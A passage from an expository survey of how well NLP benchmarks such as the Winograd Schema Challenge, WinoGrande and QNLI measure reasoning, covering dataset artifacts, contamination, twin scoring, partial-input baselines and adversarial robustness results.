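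Consistency alone can mislead, because a system that is wrong both times also changes its answer. But the three published figures together give the number of problems a system solved in both orders. If we add up the right answers before the swap, the right answers after it and the changed answers, a problem solved both times counts three times in the total. Every other problem counts once, either as one right answer with no change or as a change with no right answer. So

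solved in both orders = (right before + right after + changed − 131) / 2

| System | Right before | Right after | Answers changed | Solved in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model | 72 | 71 | 74 | 43 |
| Ensemble of 14 language models | 83 | 70 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 89 | 81 | 83 | 61 |
| Guessing, on average | 65.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 33 |

The ensemble got 11 more of the original sentences right than the single model, but it solved three fewer problems when a problem counted only if the model was right with the candidates in both orders. Its higher score therefore probably came from a preference for particular candidates. GPT-2 solved more problems in both orders than the older systems, but still fewer than half.

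Trichelair and colleagues also worried that the test was too small. A system that guesses has a 4% chance of scoring above 55% on 273 problems, and if ten such systems take the test, the chance that at least one does so is more than one in three. This is a good reason to distrust scores in the fifties, but guessing can't produce a score of 90%.

### WinoGrande and its filter

Once RoBERTa was solving about 90% of the SuperGLUE version, researchers needed a test with more problems and fewer clues. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a blank replaces the pronoun. To keep the workers from repeating the same few situations, they gave each one a random article from the how-to website WikiHow and told them to use a word from it. The workers wrote about 77,000 problems.

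Three other workers then checked each problem. The researchers kept it if most of the three chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words around the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 problems passed.

People can spot an association between "race car" and "fast", but a neural network may use patterns that no reader would notice. To find those, Sakaguchi and colleagues developed an algorithm called AFLITE, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. It works like this:

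1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems and then discard those problems.
2. Use the fine-tuned model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
3. Pick 10,000 problems at random and train a simple classifier to predict the right option from those numbers alone. The classifier is linear, so it can only weight the numbers and add them up.
4. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the other problems.
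5. Do steps 3 and 4 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
6. Give each problem a score, which is the share of its predictions that were right.
7. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, leaving in any that score below 0.75.
8. Start again from step 3, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500 problems or no more than 10,000 are left.

AFLITE flags a problem as suspect if a crude classifier keeps getting it right. One pair it removed says that William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones "because he was very weak", or "strong" in the twin. A system can solve both by matching the negative word to the person described negatively and the positive word to the other. A filter that looks for telltale words would miss this pair because no single word gives the answer away.

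The filter left 12,282 problems. It also made the lists of numbers for problems whose answer was option 1 much more similar to those for problems whose answer was option 2. The KL divergence between the two groups, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 2.53 to 0.12. Removing problems at random instead left it at 2.51.

Scores fell sharply too, as these accuracies show:

| System | Original Winograd problems | WinoGrande test |
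|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Definite Pronoun Resolution | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Definite Pronoun Resolution | 83.1 | 58.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| People (majority of three) | 96.5 | 94.0 |

Sakaguchi and colleagues took the gap as a warning that scores on the older problems overstate what the models can do. That is plausible, but the filter complicates the comparison. It removes problems that RoBERTa's embeddings make easy, whether they do so through a spurious pattern or sound knowledge about the world. A low score for RoBERTa is therefore partly a result of the filtering.

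Their own results suggest that the filter removed something useful. RoBERTa did no better than chance on the test when trained on the 9,248 filtered training problems, but scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 problems from the unfiltered set. If the discarded problems had taught only shortcuts that no longer worked on the filtered test, adding them back should have helped much less.

WinoGrande also has weaker problems than the original collection. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues point to an item in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one of the two was square, so the sentence states its own answer. The filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. By their count, 56% of the problems that remained have no twin, while Sakaguchi and colleagues had put the figure at about a third. Levesque had paired the sentences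 to guard against simple rules, and a sentence without its twin loses that protection.

By 2021, the gap between models and people on WinoGrande had narrowed to less than three points. UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 further trained on several commonsense datasets, scored 91.3%.

### Scoring twin sentences together

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to Square One* for a stricter criterion than scoring each sentence separately. Under *twin scoring*, a system gets a point only if it answers both sentences of a pair correctly.

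If a system gets each sentence in a pair right with probability p, and its two answers are independent, it gets both right with probability p². Requiring both answers to be right lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%, an accuracy of 70% to 49%, and an accuracy of 90% to 81%.

A system's answers to twin sentences aren't independent, since the sentences are almost the same. For an accuracy p of at least 50%, the twin score can be anywhere from 2p − 1, when each mistake falls in a different pair, to p, when every mistake is matched by a mistake on the other twin. A rule that always picks the first noun gets 50% of the sentences right but never both sentences in a pair. So a twin score well below the 25% expected from random guessing suggests that the system tends to give the same answer to both sentences, whatever the changed word.

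Elazar and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. They also tested the model on two partial-input baselines, which remove part of each sentence. One deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both cases the model still chose between the trophy and the suitcase. The "single" column counts each sentence separately.

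| Test | What the model read | Single | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd problems | whole sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| | no candidates | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| | part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Without the 37 associative problems | whole sentence | 89.5 | 79.1 |
| | no candidates | 58.1 | 34.4 |
| | part with the pronoun | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| WinoGrande, development set | whole sentence | 71.5 | 58.5 |
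| | no candidates | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| | part with the pronoun | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| Guessing | | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The first row means that the model got 244 of 272 sentences right, including both sentences in 108 of the 136 pairs. Those 108 pairs account for 216 of the right answers, which leaves 28 for the 28 pairs it failed. A failed pair can have at most one right answer, so each has exactly one. The model therefore chose the same candidate for both sentences in every failed pair, as if the changed word made no difference. On WinoGrande, the same arithmetic gives 74 failed pairs of this kind and another 44 where the model got both sentences wrong.

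Elazar and colleagues conclude that the original collection contains many artifacts, since a model should score at chance on sentences that no longer make sense. This seems right for some problems, but a sentence can still make sense without the candidates. Someone who reads that a thing "doesn't fit into" another because "it is too large", and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase, can work out that the trophy was probably the thing going in. Some of the 40.4% may come from this sort of knowledge, which is a kind of common sense, though not what the problem was supposed to test.

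The size of the leak also depends on how the model learned the task. When the researchers trained RoBERTa with the fill-in-the-blank loss instead of a separate classifier, its twin score without the candidates fell from 40.4% to 29.8%, while its twin score on whole sentences rose slightly, to 80.9%. With either training method, RoBERTa scored far lower on partial sentences than on whole ones.

### What models know before they train on pronouns

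Elazar and colleagues mainly object to fine-tuning. One WinoGrande training problem is about whether a steel property or a wooden one was harder. A model that learns from it that steel is hard may solve an original Winograd problem about a ball crashing through a table made of steel or styrofoam, but it won't have learned much about other materials. They think nobody can teach common sense one fact at a time, so a fair test should measure only what a model learned in pretraining.

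The test needs no training on pronouns. It replaces the pronoun with the right answer and hides the word that differs between the twin sentences, giving "because the trophy is too ___" and "because the brown suitcase is too ___". It then checks whether the model gives "large" or "small" the higher probability in each. Comparing the probabilities of the two candidate answers would be less fair, because a model may split one name into more pieces than the other.

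The largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best. It got 57.6% of the original pairs right, and 54.8% of those left after removing the associative problems. RoBERTa got 47.8% and 42.5%. No model got more than 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs right.

The abstract of their paper says that popular language models "perform randomly" under this stricter test. That describes the WinoGrande results, which Elazar and colleagues trust more because they found fewer artifacts there. But on the original problems, ALBERT scored more than twice what guessing gets, even without the associative ones. And the WinoGrande scores aren't really what random guessing would produce. The smallest BERT got 53.1% of the sentences right but only 11.1% of the pairs, which is close to the lowest pair score possible at that accuracy. It must have preferred the same word in both sentences of a pair most of the time.

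These results also depend on the filter, which had removed the problems that RoBERTa's representations made easy. One would expect RoBERTa and similar models to score near chance on the remaining problems, so such scores are weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they seem.

The models' improvement with training also has two possible explanations. ALBERT's twin score on WinoGrande rose from 17% with no training problems to 53% with 2,000, and then only to 64% with 16,000. Elazar and colleagues take the slow later gains as a sign that models learn common sense from the training problems, but inefficiently. They acknowledge that the early jump may mean ALBERT already had some of the knowledge and was learning to apply it. The second explanation seems better for the early jump, because 2,000 short problems can't cover many of the facts needed for the test.

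### Winograd sentences in pretraining text

The test problems may also have appeared in a model's pretraining text. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched the pretraining text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences like the test problems. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", they looked for sentences with "couldn't lift" followed by "was so heavy" within ten words. They then scored the matches with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

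BERT's pretraining text contained matches for 53 of the 273 original Winograd problems. BERT got 79.2% of those right and 69.5% of the others. RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text, which contained matches for 252 of the problems, and it got 91.7% of those right and 85.7% of the rest. RoBERTa's gap means little because only 21 problems had no match, and it solved 18 of them.

Exact copies of the test sentences didn't seem to help. When Emami and colleagues counted only very close matches, many of them exact copies, RoBERTa's advantage disappeared. They explain that a copy of the sentence about the man and his son doesn't reveal the answer, because its pronoun is as ambiguous as the one in the test. A sentence such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" does reveal it, because "she" can only be Melissa. By this account, the models did better because they had read similar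 sentences, which is hard to separate from learning how the world works. Emami and colleagues also note that problems with matches may be easier. Both models stayed well above chance on the original problems without matches.

A cleaner test used 64,301 pronoun problems collected from Reddit comments, which were not in either model's pretraining text. RoBERTa got 76.6% of the test problems right, well below its 91.2% on the original Winograd problems, and did no better on those with matches in its pretraining text. However, the comments are also longer and messier than Winograd sentences.

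Later collections of training text contain more of the test problems. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that several widely used collections contain problems from the Winograd Schema Challenge and from parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE. A later study of paraphrased problems found 58.2% of the Winograd problems in RedPajama and around 30% in The Pile. The argument that copies in the training text don't help is also weaker for newer models, because many web pages and papers now quote a problem together with its answer.

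### Scores and label checks from 2025

Newer models don't need special training on pronoun problems. In 2020, GPT-3 got 88.3% of the original Winograd problems right without fine-tuning, although its training text included some of them. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, asked how many of the remaining errors come from bad questions. They built *platinum benchmarks*, in which every question should have one clear right answer. To do this, they gave 200 of the Winograd problems to several leading models and read every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed five as badly written and found no wrong labels. This method can miss a bad question if all the models agree with its label.

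The remaining 195 problems gave these results:

| Model | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 3 | 98.5 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 5 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10 | 94.9 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 14 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 88.7 |
| Mistral Small | 39 | 80.0 |

Faults in the questions caused only about 10% of the errors on the Winograd problems across all the models tested, so most of the errors were the models' own. In one problem, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

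On the original problems, the best models nevertheless match or beat the human scores, which range from 92.1% to 96.5% in the two most careful studies. Vendrow and colleagues didn't use twin scoring, but the limits worked out above give a minimum for it. Each error can spoil at most one pair, so a system that is right 98.5% of the time must get at least 97% of the pairs right on a fully paired test. RoBERTa got 79.4%. By January 2025, then, the best models had overcome two of the earlier failures on the original problems. They no longer needed training on thousands of pronoun problems, and they rarely gave the same answer to both sentences of a pair. Stronger models have come out since, but the newest ones rarely have a published Winograd score because developers tend to drop a benchmark once scores get this high.

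These results can't rule out that the problems were in the models' training data. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tried to test this by rewriting the 1,267 development problems of WinoGrande so that the blank comes at the end. They had five language models write the paraphrases and corrected 433 of them by hand. They also discarded 82 of the original problems (about 6.5%) as faulty, which suggests a perfect score on WinoGrande would be suspicious.

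Every model tested did worse on the paraphrases. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. On 100 of the original Winograd problems, which the models were more likely to have seen, it fell from 88% to 66%. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande scores overestimate the models' reasoning.

But Gevers and colleagues changed the scoring along with the wording. On the original sentences, they filled in each candidate and compared how probable the model found the words after it. The reworded sentences end with the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A name can then win just because it is common or short. Trichelair and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-2, which got 69.2% when they counted only the later words but 64.5% when they counted the whole sentence, including the candidate. Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that the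 scoring could explain the drop, although they think the new method measures the skill better.

Memorisation probably isn't the main cause. The researchers found none of the WinoGrande development problems in The Pile and only 22 in RedPajama, and models trained on these collections also did worse on the paraphrases. The measurements look unreliable for at least one model, since Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters got 66% on the original WinoGrande sentences, where Google had reported 83.7%. All the models in the study were released in 2024 or earlier, and none performed nearly as well as the best models in Vendrow and colleagues' test, so the results are weak evidence about those models.

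### What the defeat of the challenge established

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the Winograd Schema Challenge's three original authors, wrote in 2022 that the challenge "has largely been overcome", but they didn't conclude that the systems had common sense. In their view, the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but failed as a test of commonsense reasoning.

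They argue in part that people and machines can solve the same problem in different ways. They had assumed that nobody could work out who "they" are in the sentence about the councillors and the demonstrators without knowing why councils refuse permits. They now call that a mistake, because models trained on enough text do very well at pronouns and, they think, do so without reasoning the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a February 2011 email, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language.

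They also point out that the problems cover little. Only one schema involves reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs, and every answer is a noun that appears in the text. Ordinary pronouns often refer to something unstated, like "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home".

Their argument about coverage is stronger than their argument about how models solve the problems. A high score on a few hundred sentences about trophies and permits can't show that a system would cope in areas the sentences don't cover, whatever method it uses. But a machine that doesn't reason as people do may still have common-sense knowledge. Showing that it lacks the knowledge would require tasks where the knowledge matters and the system fails. Their best evidence of such failures comes from collections that ask a system to pick the right explanation for its answer, where models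 that chose the right noun often chose the wrong explanation. The argument also cites nonsensical answers from GPT-3 and other systems of the time, but much stronger models have since replaced those systems, so these failures would need testing again.

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions could test common sense, because developers can always train a system on questions of the same kind. They suggest having a system read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. When they designed the original challenge, they considered asking systems to explain their answers but decided against it because they saw no clear way to score the explanations.

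## What cues remain in QNLI and other converted data

Elazar and colleagues deleted the candidates from Winograd sentences to see how many problems a model could still get right. Researchers run a similar check on entailment data, usually a stricter one in which the model never sees the missing part, even in training. Such a model is called a *partial-input baseline*. The most common one reads only the hypothesis. If the label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, this model should do no better than the majority baseline.

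A score well above that baseline means that something in the hypothesis predicts the label. A score at the baseline is weaker evidence that no such cue exists, because a better model might find one. The check also can't show whether a model uses the cue when it has both texts.

### What the hypothesis gives away

Poliak and colleagues ran this check on ten datasets. They took a network that encodes premise and hypothesis separately, removed the premise, and trained it on each dataset. They later did the same with most of the 13 datasets in their recast collection. The table compares some of the results with the best score either paper reports for a system given both texts.

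| Dataset | Who or what made the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowdworkers | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MNLI | crowdworkers | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| Pronouns (DPR) | program | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Semantic roles | program | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| Paraphrases | program | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| Named entities | program | 50.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
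| Review sentiment | program | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.5 |

A model that saw only the hypothesis achieved 63% of the best system's lead over the majority baseline on SNLI, and 44% on MNLI. This is partly due to the workers' writing habits. "Nobody" appeared in 52 of the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, and all 52 were contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared in 108, of which 88% were contradictions. SNLI's premises are photo captions, mostly about people doing things, so a worker could quickly contradict almost any of them by writing that the person is asleep.

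The converted datasets vary in how much the hypothesis alone reveals the label, from not at all to almost completely. On semantic roles, a network without access to the premise outperformed the best published system that used it.

In the pronoun data, the hypothesis alone reveals little about the label, because the program makes both hypotheses from one sentence and they differ only in the candidate. Sometimes the word that distinguishes the twins lies outside the part that the hypothesis repeats, as in the schema about free tickets. "George was particularly eager to see it" is true for one twin and false for the other, so guessing from the hypothesis alone is no better than a coin toss. In other schemas the hypotheses are "John was hungry" and "Bill was hungry", and the names give no clue to the answer. The hypothesis can reveal the label only when a candidate goes naturally with the clause,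 as in the associative problems that Trichelair and colleagues found.

The sentiment data is protected in the same way. The program turns each review into two hypotheses, one saying that a person liked the film and one saying that they didn't, and picks the person's name at random.

The role data has no such pairing. Each hypothesis comes from one rating, and many are true or false whatever the premise says. For example, "Mr. Falls was sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. The network got 94.4% of hypotheses of this type right without a premise, against a majority baseline of 76.3%. Some labels in the entity data can also be guessed without the premise, for a similar reason. Its hypotheses state what kind of thing a name refers to, and "Hong Kong" appears 130 times in the training data, always as a location.

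The paraphrase data gives away its labels more subtly, through grammar. The program replaced a word with a good paraphrase to make entailed hypotheses and with a bad one to make the others, so some of the others are ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked the grammar of 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of the correct label and the network's answer. Among entailed hypotheses, 88% of those the network got right and 68% of those it got wrong were grammatical. Among the others, the figures were 20% and 38%. Weighting these figures by how often the network was right on each label, a rule that calls hypotheses entailed exactly when they are grammatical should get about 76% of the pairs right. The network got 62% on the same data, so it probably missed much of this cue.

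Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, checked a wider collection of 36 datasets, many of them converted, each meant to test one language skill. In 11 of them, a RoBERTa model showed the desired pattern, doing well with both texts and badly with the hypothesis alone. In 12, it did well either way. In the remaining 13, having the premise made no significant difference. Chen and Gao cite low partial-input scores as a sign that their conversion "yields data of high quality", but the model did well with the hypothesis alone in a third of the datasets.

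### Word overlap

A cue can also depend on both texts, so that a hypothesis-only model can't find it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether models trained on MNLI assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs fit this assumption and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to.

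HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, is a test set of 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but in half the pairs the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, and all four scored well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, but most of their scores on the non-entailed pairs were under 10%, while guessing would get 50%. BERT got none right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as when "The judge called the lawyer" was paired with "The lawyer called the judge". It got 39% when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis had one of them acting on the other.

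Much of the problem seems to come from the training data. Other work had found that BERT handles some grammar well, and McCoy and colleagues reduced the errors by adding HANS-like examples to the training set. The 261 counterexamples in MNLI do little to correct the overlap assumption, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can handle those 133 with a separate rule about "not" and keep the assumption.

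The rule that selected pairs for QNLI was meant to remove this kind of cue, and on one measure of overlap it slightly reverses it. In the Harlow Bridge example, the two positive pairs had similarities of 0.79 and 0.93, and the two negative pairs both had 0.91, so the negatives are slightly more similar on average. This should hold across the dataset if the negative is always the most similar wrong sentence, because the rule allows a wrong sentence to be much more similar to the question than the correct one, but not the reverse. A classifier that accepted pairs with high similarity would therefore do slightly worse than chance.

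The rule offers no protection against the mistakes that HANS tests, because averages of word vectors ignore word order.

The rule also leaves a lot for a system to learn from the words alone. In the GLUE paper, a classifier got 72.1% of the QNLI test right from the averaged vectors. Four published sentence encoders, which do take account of word order, scored between 72.7% and 78.6%. The best model in the paper, trained on all nine tasks with ELMo and attention, reached 79.8%. So about three quarters of the best model's lead over guessing was available to a classifier that had no idea of word order. (These are test scores. The paper's development table appears to have QNLI and RTE the wrong way round for the averaged vectors and the published encoders.)

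### Matching the type of answer

Averaged vectors could capture the type of answer a question needs. "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" asks for a date. In the example, the positive sentence says that engineers opened "it" in 1931, and the negative says which river the bridge crosses. A program that accepts any sentence with a date labels both correctly without checking what happened in 1931.

The same program would fail on "A flood damaged the bridge in 1953, and the town closed it for eight months", but the selection rule didn't choose that sentence because another one was more similar to the question. The rule picks competing sentences by their overall similarity to the question, so they may or may not contain the right type of answer.

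If every answer to a "when" question is in a sentence with a date, and 40% of the rival sentences also have a date, the program accepts all the positives and rejects 60% of the negatives, which gives 80% accuracy. Those percentages are invented, but the real data has negatives both with and without dates. The question about when the third *Digimon* series began comes with a sentence that has no date, which the program would correctly reject. The question about the year of Robert Louis Stevenson's death comes with a sentence about 1830, which the program would wrongly accept.

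A partial-input baseline for QNLI would read only the question or only the sentence. The question alone should be nearly useless if each question has one positive and one negative pair. The sentence alone might help, since a sentence full of names, dates and numbers is more likely to contain the answer to a question. Poliak and colleagues did not test QNLI. Wang and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only check for GLUE, but on a separate set of diagnostic pairs that experts had written, where it scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance for three labels.

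### Shuffling the question

We can test more directly what a model relies on by altering one part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several GLUE tasks and collected development examples that each model got right, half of them positive. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example, which in QNLI was the question. In a milder test, they swapped two nouns.

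| Task | Still right after shuffling | Still right after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 94.3 |

A model that rejected every scrambled question would score 50% on QNLI, because it would still label the negative pairs correctly. Even if all the lost QNLI predictions were on positive pairs, the models still accepted at least 79% of the scrambled questions that they had accepted in the right order. RoBERTa's base version got 92.6% of the original development pairs right and kept 91.1% of its correct answers after shuffling, so it would label roughly 84% of QNLI correctly with the words of every question in random order.

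In one example, the question is "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" and the sentence says that he managed Apollo from January 1964 until the first manned landing in July 1969. RoBERTa labeled the pair as entailment, and still did so with 96% confidence when the question was shuffled to "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?"

Pham and colleagues think a system that understood language would reject such a scrambled question, and they conclude that GLUE doesn't necessarily require syntax or complex reasoning. Their conclusion seems right for QNLI. Their claim about rejecting the question is less convincing, because its words have only one sensible arrangement and most people could work out what it meant. Pham and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people tolerated scrambled sentences.

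Swapping the nouns is the better test because it produces a grammatical question with a different meaning. RoBERTa was 99% confident that the sentence answered "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", but the sentence doesn't answer it. A person might also take the question for a slip of the tongue, but would probably notice the swap.

Pham and colleagues also looked inside RoBERTa for the parts that connect the question to the sentence. Among the 144 *attention heads* in its base version, components that link words in the input to one another, they found 15 that link similar words across the two texts, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever they appear. On 5,000 pairs that the model had classified correctly, switching off these 15 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

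This is good evidence that the model needs word matching, but not that it simply accepts pairs with many matches. If it did, losing the heads should have made it reject sentences that contain the answer. Without the heads, accuracy fell only to 91% on 1,453 positive pairs. It fell to 78% on a set with as many negatives added, so if the positives were the same ones, the model got only about 65% of the negatives right. It mostly made the opposite mistake and accepted sentences that lack the answer. Perhaps it uses the matches to find the relevant part of a sentence and then checks what is there.

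In a last experiment, they first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from ones with two words swapped, then trained it on QNLI. The resulting model relied more on word order, and its accuracy on shuffled questions fell from 91.1% to 82.4%. On the ordinary development set, it averaged 92.7%, against 92.6% without the extra training, so QNLI scores hardly reflect the difference between the two models.

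### Sentences written to mislead

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) instead changed examples so that the right answer stayed the same but models got it wrong. For QNLI, they started with 1,000 development pairs and used programs to replace words with synonyms or typos, or to paraphrase sentences. They kept a rewritten pair only if a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a RoBERTa ensemble all mislabeled it and at least four of five annotators still gave it the original label. They then added, without this filter, 219 pairs with a distraction, such as a random web address, and 137 pairs based on tests that other researchers had designed by hand. The final QNLI test has 968 pairs.

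One of the original examples asks for the population of the Dutch Republic before an emigration. The sentence paired with it calls the influx huge compared with the whole population, but breaks off at "amounted to ca." The program that split the paragraph into sentences evidently treated the full stop in "ca." as the end of a sentence, which cut off the number. The label is "not entailment", and the models got it right until a web address appeared after the question. They then predicted "entailment", although the sentence doesn't contain the answer, only nearly all of the question's content words.

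The table gives results for six models that the team fine-tuned on the ordinary QNLI training data. The last column covers 57 of the 968 pairs, and those 57 come from an earlier test called AdvSQuAD.

| Model | All 968 pairs | 57 AdvSQuAD pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 39.8 | 10.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 52.5 | 35.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| T5-large | 57.6 | 52.6 |
| DeBERTa-large | 57.9 | 54.4 |
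| ALBERT-XXL | 63.8 | 43.9 |

The scores in the middle column are very low, but 612 of the 968 pairs are in the test because they fooled models much like the ones in the table. Such pairs were hard to find. On average, one method of attack produced a rewrite that survived all the filters for only 3.9% of the QNLI pairs that the models had originally got right. That figure somewhat understates how easily the models were fooled, since a rewrite that fooled only one of the three didn't count. Still, the low scores largely reflect rare failures and don't show how often a model would fail on ordinary text with a few typos.

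People didn't find the filtered pairs easy either. A single annotator matched the majority on 85% of them, and annotators agreed less on QNLI than on any of the four other tasks in the benchmark.

The AdvSQuAD pairs are better evidence about cues. Their sentences share words with the question and look like an answer, but don't answer it. For the bridge, an equivalent would be "The Marlow Bridge opened in 1874". The correct label is always "not entailment", while word overlap and answer type both point to "entailment". The team included these pairs without first checking which ones fooled BERT or RoBERTa. None of the six models did clearly better than guessing, and BERT-large got 6 of the 57 pairs right. With so few pairs, chance can move a score by about 13 points either way, so the order of the better models means little. But BERT-large's score is far outside that range, and models of its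 type label more than 92% of QNLI correctly.

All of these models came out between 2018 and 2020. Today's models are much stronger, but testing them on the same pairs is of limited use. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used the benchmark's public development set, which has 148 QNLI pairs. Most of the attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, so a later model can do well on them because it has different weaknesses. It may also have been trained on the original pairs, which have been public since GLUE came out. A fair test of a current model would need new distractor sentences written against that model.

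### Questions about the news

QNLI comes from Wikipedia, and so does much of the text on which models pretrain. A model pretrained on the article about Stevenson may have learned that he died in 1894. It could then reject a sentence about 1830 because the year is wrong, without using the rest of the sentence. This would be real knowledge, but it would help much less with questions on texts outside the pretraining data.

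In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 19 models trained on QNLI and tested them on 119,525 pairs converted to the QNLI format from NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. Scores ranged from 74.3% for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to 81.7% for T5-large. Human annotators, who saw only instructions and a few examples from the original task, scored 81.1% on a sample of 1,000. QNLI was one of three tasks out of eight where the best model beat people on unfamiliar data.

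All the models were much less accurate on the news pairs than on the Wikipedia ones. BERT-large fell from about 92% to 78.8%, and RoBERTa-large from about 95% to 79.7%. But people also did worse, falling from the 91.2% that Nangia and Bowman measured on QNLI to 81.1%, so much of the models' loss probably comes from the news pairs being harder or having worse labels. The models lost three to five points more than people did, which gives an estimate of how much they gained from the familiar source and any other cue peculiar to QNLI. The estimate is very rough because the two groups of people differed in education and training.

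The result makes it unlikely that the models had merely memorised facts from Wikipedia or quirks of SQuAD's crowdworkers. The models could still have relied on word overlap and answer type, which should work on news as well. The main text of *GLUE-X* doesn't explain how the team chose the negative sentences. If the team drew them at random from the article, overlap would be a better cue on the news pairs than on QNLI.

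### Cues that also work elsewhere

One could reasonably object to calling all of these cues flaws. A cue that works on both Wikipedia and the news is arguably part of answering questions, and people who skim a page for a date also look for digits first. Poliak and colleagues concede something similar about the role data, where a model can use the fact that campaigns aren't sentient without reading the premise. They call this kind of regularity "not strictly wrong" and object mainly that such examples no longer test inference from the text.

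The objection is weaker for some cues than for others. Broken grammar marks the wrong answers in the paraphrase data only because of how the program swapped words, and we wouldn't expect false statements in a newspaper to be ungrammatical. The word "nobody" marks contradictions in SNLI because workers were in a hurry. A model that relies on either cue has learned about the dataset. The objection is stronger for answer type and overlap, since a sentence without a date can't answer most questions about when something happened.

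Whether a system can rely on word overlap and answer type depends on how often those cues lead to a wrong answer where people use it. In Wikipedia paragraphs, they rarely do. A paragraph about one bridge seldom mentions the opening of another, and few of its sentences contain the question's words and the right type of answer without answering the question. That is why a model can score over 90% on QNLI and fail on the AdvSQuAD sentences.

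The sentences a search engine returns differ from QNLI's mix because they all resemble the question. In the searches that Khot and colleagues ran for SciTail, at most about one sentence in six supported the answer. Since all the candidates overlap with the question, overlap is little help in choosing among them. A system must instead judge whether a similar sentence answers the question, a skill that QNLI tests only lightly.

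## Whether a skill measured in one format appears in another

A model that learned from QNLI to judge whether a sentence answers a question should also get better at answering questions, while one that learned only which cues predict the labels would gain little. Researchers test this by training a model on one task and measuring how much it improves on another, or by asking it the same question in different ways.

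### Training on one task and testing on another

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, added a step between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained BERT-large on a big labelled dataset, such as MNLI or the Quora question pairs (QQP), and only then fine-tuned it on the task they cared about. These are its scores on GLUE's development sets, with the first release of QNLI:

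| Final task | No extra step | MNLI first | QQP first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.0 | 83.4 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| WNLI | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
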